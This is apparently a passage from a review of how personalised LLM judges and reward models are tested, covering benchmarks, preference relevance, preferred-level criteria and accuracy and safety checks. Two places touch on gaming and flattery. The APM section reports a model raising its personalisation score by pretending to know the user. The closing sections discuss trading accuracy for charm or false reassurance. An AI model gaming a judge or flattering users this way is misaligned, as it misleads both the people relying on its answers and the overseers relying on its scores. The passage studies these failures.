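Researchers usually check an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. This works poorly when the right verdict depends on one user. Suppose an evaluator predicts that the informal tenant will prefer the letter that opens with "Hi", but three people who have read his profile choose the other one. The raters could be wrong, because they are guessing too. Only the tenant knows which letter he would rather send, and researchers usually haven't asked him.

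Tests of the evaluators described so far get around this in different ways. PREF's test assumes that one answer to each question suits the user, PARL's treats the user's own text as the best answer, and P-GenRM's main test uses choices that real users made. Real choices are the best evidence, but when one answer is better for nearly everyone, an evaluator can predict the choice without reading the user's profile.

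### Predicting a choice from a description

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tests how well language models predict a person's choice from a description of that person. It uses four datasets that record what each person chose or wrote. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4, the best of the four models on average. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Accuracy |
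|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two texts reflects the person's traits | 94.6% |
| PRISM | Which of two chatbot answers the person preferred | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | How the person answered a survey question | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | How the person responded to an upsetting news article | 59.1% |

The first task is much easier because one of the texts openly shows the trait. In the other tasks, the description may contain nothing relevant. For instance, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't reveal what they like to drink.

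Dong and colleagues therefore asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100, and used 80 as the threshold for high certainty. GPT-4 was right in 80% of its high-certainty predictions on OpinionQA and 60% of the rest. On PRISM, the figures were 91% and 70%. But only 16% of its OpinionQA predictions and 12% of its PRISM predictions reached the threshold. Certainty ratings can help identify the few verdicts to rely on, but they don't make the judge better at predicting choices. Their usefulness also depends on the model, since GPT-3.5 was no more accurate when it was certain. Allowing a tie didn't serve the same purpose, because the models rarely chose it.

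An evaluator can also be highly certain for reasons that have little to do with the user. When Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a person's religion, its certainty was still high for 92 PRISM choices, and 88% of those choices were right. Its overall accuracy, calculated from the paper's counts, was 72.7% with either religion alone or the full description. In many PRISM pairs, one answer is better whoever the user is. On OpinionQA, where neither survey answer is better than the other, the full description raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

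Three outside raters predicted each of 300 OpinionQA answers, and their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Such raters are a poor standard for checking an evaluator, because even an evaluator that always predicted the respondent's real answer would agree with their majority vote only 63% of the time.

These models are obsolete, but a lack of information about the user limits newer ones too. In the preliminary test for P-GenRM, the best combination of user information raised o3's accuracy on PRISM by only about four points. A 2026 benchmark shows that newer models do far better when told exactly what the user wants.

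### Good answers that don't suit the user

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to separate what a user wants from what makes an answer good in general. They took 2,830 questions from an existing collection that includes each user's earlier posts and a rubric of about five points the user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that follows the rubric and a rejected one that avoids it. For example, one user has a problem at work and needs advice on talking to a supervisor, but the rejected answer gives technical advice.

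Five people split the answers and rated each from 1 to 5. The researchers sent faulty answers back for rewriting, affecting 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The ranges below cover the benchmark's three subject areas.

| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
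| Fit to the user's rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The answers differ mainly in how well they fit the user. Ma and colleagues say this is the only difference, but the rejected answers also score 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on the general qualities. The raters worked from the rubrics and were not the users, so their ratings confirm that the answers follow or break the rubrics, but not that the users would have made the same choices.

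The main test gives evaluators the question and the two answers but not the user profile, so the results don't measure how well they use information about a person. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any subject area, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71% across the three areas, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74%. Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote all the answers.

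These scores show how often a judge using its general standard for a good answer makes the same choice as the user's rubric. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal wishes, such as advice on talking to a supervisor, are also common sense. The small differences in quality between answers may also help the judge choose correctly. Style provides some clues too. A simple classifier using only the frequency of common words such as "the" could tell chosen answers from rejected ones 61% to 65% of the time. However, paraphrasing every answer changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about two points, so they did not rely heavily on particular wording.

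When Gemini 3 Flash received the true rubric as well as the profile, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. This agrees with RubricBench's finding that judges do much better with the right criteria. However, the test was easy because Gemini had written the answers to follow or avoid these same criteria.

Testing without the profile is also a useful control for other benchmarks. *Towards Natural Personalization* reports that models scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions, but much closer to chance when they judged one option at a time. If a user dislikes fish, the three wrong options may all contain fish, so a model can find the right one without the profile by picking the odd one out.

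### Adding the user profile

Separate experiments tested whether a profile made up of the ten earlier posts most relevant to the question helps. Adding the posts directly to the input lowered the evaluators' average accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute this to ordinary reward models being trained only on questions and answers. They then trained a second model to predict the user's rubric from the question and the posts, and gave the evaluators this rubric instead of the posts. This recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level without a profile.

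They also trained five kinds of personalised reward model, with and without a profile, and tested each in the three subject areas. The profile helped in 12 of 15 comparisons for models with 8 billion parameters, but in only 5 for models with 3 billion. For two of the five methods, the version without a profile still received some information about the user, so these comparisons don't fully isolate the profile's effect. The best result with a profile was 70.5%, below Gemini's best without one.

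A benchmark should also predict which evaluators lead to better answers in use. To test this, Ma and colleagues used six reward models both to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model and to train that model. An LLM judge then scored the answers on the users' rubrics. The Spearman correlation between the benchmark's ranking of the six reward models and the quality of the answers was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training. For two older datasets of personal preferences, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.14.

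The evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts such results. With only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark, about 54%, led to the second-best answers in both tests. Ma and colleagues measured each model's accuracy precisely, as their confidence intervals show, but this doesn't make up for having so few models.

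### Making a judge's bias cancel out

The balanced style scores in *APM* keep a system that ignores the user from gaining, on average, by pleasing the judge. Its main benchmark achieves the same by randomising users' preferences:

1. Give each simulated user a trait, such as writing enthusiastically or dryly, and have a model write messages in that manner.
2. Link the traits to preferred styles of answer at random, and keep the links hidden. Enthusiastic users may want elaborate answers in one run and plain ones in the next.
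3. Have a judge score how strongly an answer shows each style, without telling it anything about the user.
4. Add the scores for styles the user likes, and subtract those for styles the user dislikes.

A system can learn the links from some users' reactions and then be tested on other users. Suppose there are two users, one enthusiastic and one dry, and answers differ in style only in how elaborate they are. The judge is biased towards high scores and gives 9 to an elaborate answer, 8 to a standard one and 6 to a plain one. The table compares a system that gives everyone the standard answer, one that assumes enthusiastic people like elaborate answers, and one that has learned the link.

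| Run | User | Wants | Standard answer | Assumption | Learned link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enthusiastic | Elaborate | +8 | +9 | +9 |
| 1 | Dry | Plain | −8 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 | Enthusiastic | Plain | −8 | −9 | −6 |
| 2 | Dry | Elaborate | +8 | +6 | +9 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Only the system that learned the link scores above zero. If the judge scored every answer two points lower, all three averages would stay the same.

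The general proof is short. Let aᵢ be the user's value on trait i, Cⱼᵢ the link from that trait to style j, and Jⱼ(y) the judge's score for that style in answer y. For a system that ignores the user, the expected reward is

E[reward] = Σ E[Cⱼᵢ] × E[aᵢ × Jⱼ(y)] = 0

This assumes that each link averages zero over the possible runs and is independent of the user's traits, the prompt and the answer. The judge can have any bias, because the bias is multiplied by that zero average.

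The result holds only on average, so a system that ignores the user can still do well in a single run by luck. The result also doesn't guarantee that such a system wins half its comparisons. Suppose the preference for a style is +1 in 90% of runs and −9 in the other 10%. The preference averages zero, but an answer that shows more of that style wins 90% of the time. For a win rate of 50%, with ties split evenly, each set of preferences must be as likely as its exact opposite.

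The theorem also doesn't make the judge accurate. If the judge in the example gave 9 to elaborate answers and 8 to plain ones, the system that learned the link would score only 0.5. If the judge couldn't tell elaborate answers from plain ones, that system would score zero, the same as a system that had learned nothing.

Without this design, a model can raise its score by pretending to know the user. This raised one model's personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10 when the judge had no profile of the user, but only from 0.81 to 1.78 when the judge had a detailed one.

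The random links make *APM* less realistic, because people's traits and preferences are related. Someone who uses technical terms correctly can probably follow them in an answer, but *APM* gives no credit for inferring this. Its users and their messages are also artificial. Although *APM* is a good test of whether a system learns from evidence about users, it is a poor test of how well the system would serve real people.

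### Knowing when a preference applies

The tests so far assume that the user's preferences are relevant to the request. An assistant that remembers a preference also has to notice when that preference doesn't apply. Someone may enjoy jokes and emojis in everyday chat but not want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten invented users and 39 formal writing tasks. Each user had about 152 stored facts, five of which were preferences about style or form of address. Three of the researchers independently decided which preferences belonged in which message, and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. The benchmark measured how often models applied preferences that belonged and preferences that didn't. The last two columns show results for prompts with an added instruction to apply only suitable preferences.

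| Model | Unsuitable, applied | Suitable, applied | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

One model wrote to an insurance agent under the user's nickname, "Rambo". Another turned the documents for a legal dispute into a school newsletter.

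Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules that apply everywhere, and that models that follow suitable preferences more often also misapply unsuitable ones more often. The table supports this only in part. These four models applied suitable preferences about equally often but differed by 45 points on unsuitable ones. One instruction removed most of the errors for Gemini and Claude, so they can evidently often identify an unsuitable preference but don't leave it out unless asked. The benchmark also contains only clear cases, excluding those where people might reasonably disagree, such as a message to a former partner.

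*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) includes harder cases. A model is given a request and a remembered preference, and decides whether the preference should determine the answer, support it alongside other suggestions, or play no part. For example, a user's preference for strong rhythms should play no part when they ask for something to fall asleep to.

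People correctly identified 86% of the irrelevant preferences. Four models identified between 6% and 38%, with GPT-5 at 12%, even though the prompt told them to consider whether each preference applied. Some of these errors may be mild, since a model that chose "support" might only have added one unnecessary suggestion. The results don't show a clear trend to support the paper's claim that more capable models do worse, and the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest score.

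Feng and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an answer against the user's intent rather than its consistency with stored preferences. They suggest inferring the intent from the wording of the request:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Suppose that, from memory alone, the user seems equally likely to want rhythmic or calm music. Someone who wanted rhythmic music to fall asleep to would probably say so, and would use the plain wording only 10% of the time. Someone who wanted calm music would use it 40% of the time. The probability that this user wants rhythmic music is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. A method based on this idea ranks the possible intents instead of calculating probabilities. When each request came with several preferences, the method raised the share of correct decisions about them from 40% to 52%.

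Both studies tested models that write answers, but a judge also needs to recognize when a preference doesn't apply. If it rewards every sign of the user's taste, it will prefer a court letter with jokes to one without. Researchers could check this by giving the judge the same user profile and the same two styles of message, once for a friend and once for a court, and seeing whether its preference reverses.

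### Criteria with a preferred level

Some preferences concern how much of a quality a user wants. A novice might want a little technical detail about heat pumps, while an engineer might want a lot. The criterion "includes technical detail" can't capture this if more detail always earns a higher score. A negative weight doesn't help either, because the best answer would then contain no technical detail.

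Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, let the top score depend on the level the user prefers. For an answer r, the overall score is

alignment = Σ wⱼ × gⱼ(r, vⱼ)

where vⱼ is the user's preferred level of quality j, gⱼ scores how well the answer matches that level, and wⱼ is the quality's importance to the user. A simple version of gⱼ would be 5 minus the distance between the answer's level and the preferred one. An answer with a technical level of 4 would then score 3 for a novice who prefers level 2, and 4 for an engineer who prefers level 5. At level 2, the scores would be 5 and 2. A judge that understood the criterion would reverse its ranking of the two answers when the user changed.

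In the paper, an LLM judge compares the answer with a written description of each level. One invented user is a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi who asks about percentages at a school party. She prefers level 2 for algebra and level 3 for percentages. A clear, correct worked solution gets full marks on both, but scores only 2.82 out of 5 overall. It loses marks for having no diagrams, gardening analogies or link to her daily life.

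The rubric has 23 such preferences for a single arithmetic problem, so this invented user, like those in Contextualized Evaluations, may be too demanding. Three annotators agreed only moderately about which qualities mattered for a task (kappa = 0.46).

Li and colleagues used these rubrics to test whether 21 models could discover users' preferences by asking questions. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, the final answers fitted the user worse than answers written without asking any. The models asked fewer than two questions on average, although they had up to five turns.

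### Criteria that should hold for every user

A user's preferences shouldn't change every part of a verdict. Li and colleagues require an answer to be correct as well as suited to the user, and they check correctness separately. The separate check matters because personalisation can reduce accuracy. When models received a user's preferences, their average accuracy fell from 65.2% to 61.8%. Accuracy fell most on competition mathematics but rose on some questions about everyday situations.

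*APM* also found that the method that adapted best to users lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 4.5 points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 10.5 on a test of common falsehoods and 14.1 on a test of age bias. An evaluator that scored only fit to the user would have missed these losses.

The simplest way to protect accuracy is to require it before an answer's fit to the user counts. Suppose accuracy instead makes up 30% of the score and fit makes up 70%. A false answer that fits perfectly scores 0.70, while a true one that fits half as well scores 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, so the false answer wins. But a strict requirement treats a wrong date in a long essay like a wrong dose of medicine, so the evaluator still has to judge how serious an error is, as well as find it.

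Someone may prefer to hear that their business plan is sound, and false reassurance would satisfy that preference. The usual argument against letting users decide how much accuracy they want is that those who ask a factual question are relying on the answer. They can't weigh an error they don't know about, and they may no longer be satisfied once they discover it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't test for this kind of flattery.

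An evaluator shouldn't apply the rule too literally. A user who asks for a fantasy story doesn't want it checked against physics, a teacher may need a false statement for pupils to correct, and an explanation for a ten-year-old has to leave things out. In these cases, the user knows that the text isn't a full or literal account. The criterion that holds for everyone is that an answer shouldn't mislead someone about something they are relying on it for, which is narrower than requiring every sentence to be true. The user can still choose how much precision they want.

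Safety is harder to check because the risk depends on the user. In tests by Kempermann and colleagues, the same advice was safe for some people and somewhat unsafe for others, so advice may have to differ between people to be safe for everyone.

Suppose someone who dislikes warnings asks how to recharge a heat pump that contains a flammable refrigerant. A heating engineer would already know the danger, and a paragraph about it would waste her time. Another argument for leaving it out is that competent adults may take risks with their own safety and are entitled to plain information. But an evaluator can't be sure that the profile is right, since it may have inferred "engineer" from a few technical words. If the profile is wrong, leaving out the warning could cause a fire, whereas an expert could read past it in a few seconds. An explosion could also injure neighbours who never agreed to the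 risk.

This suggests treating risks to the user differently from risks to others. A user's preference can reasonably affect a warning's length and wording. A warning may also be unnecessary when the profile gives strong evidence of expertise. But a preference doesn't justify approving an answer that endangers other people, because the user can't consent for them.

If a criterion applies to everyone, evaluators can report it separately from fit to the user, as *Towards Natural Personalization* does with general helpfulness. Training a model on a single combined score may teach it to give up accuracy for charm.
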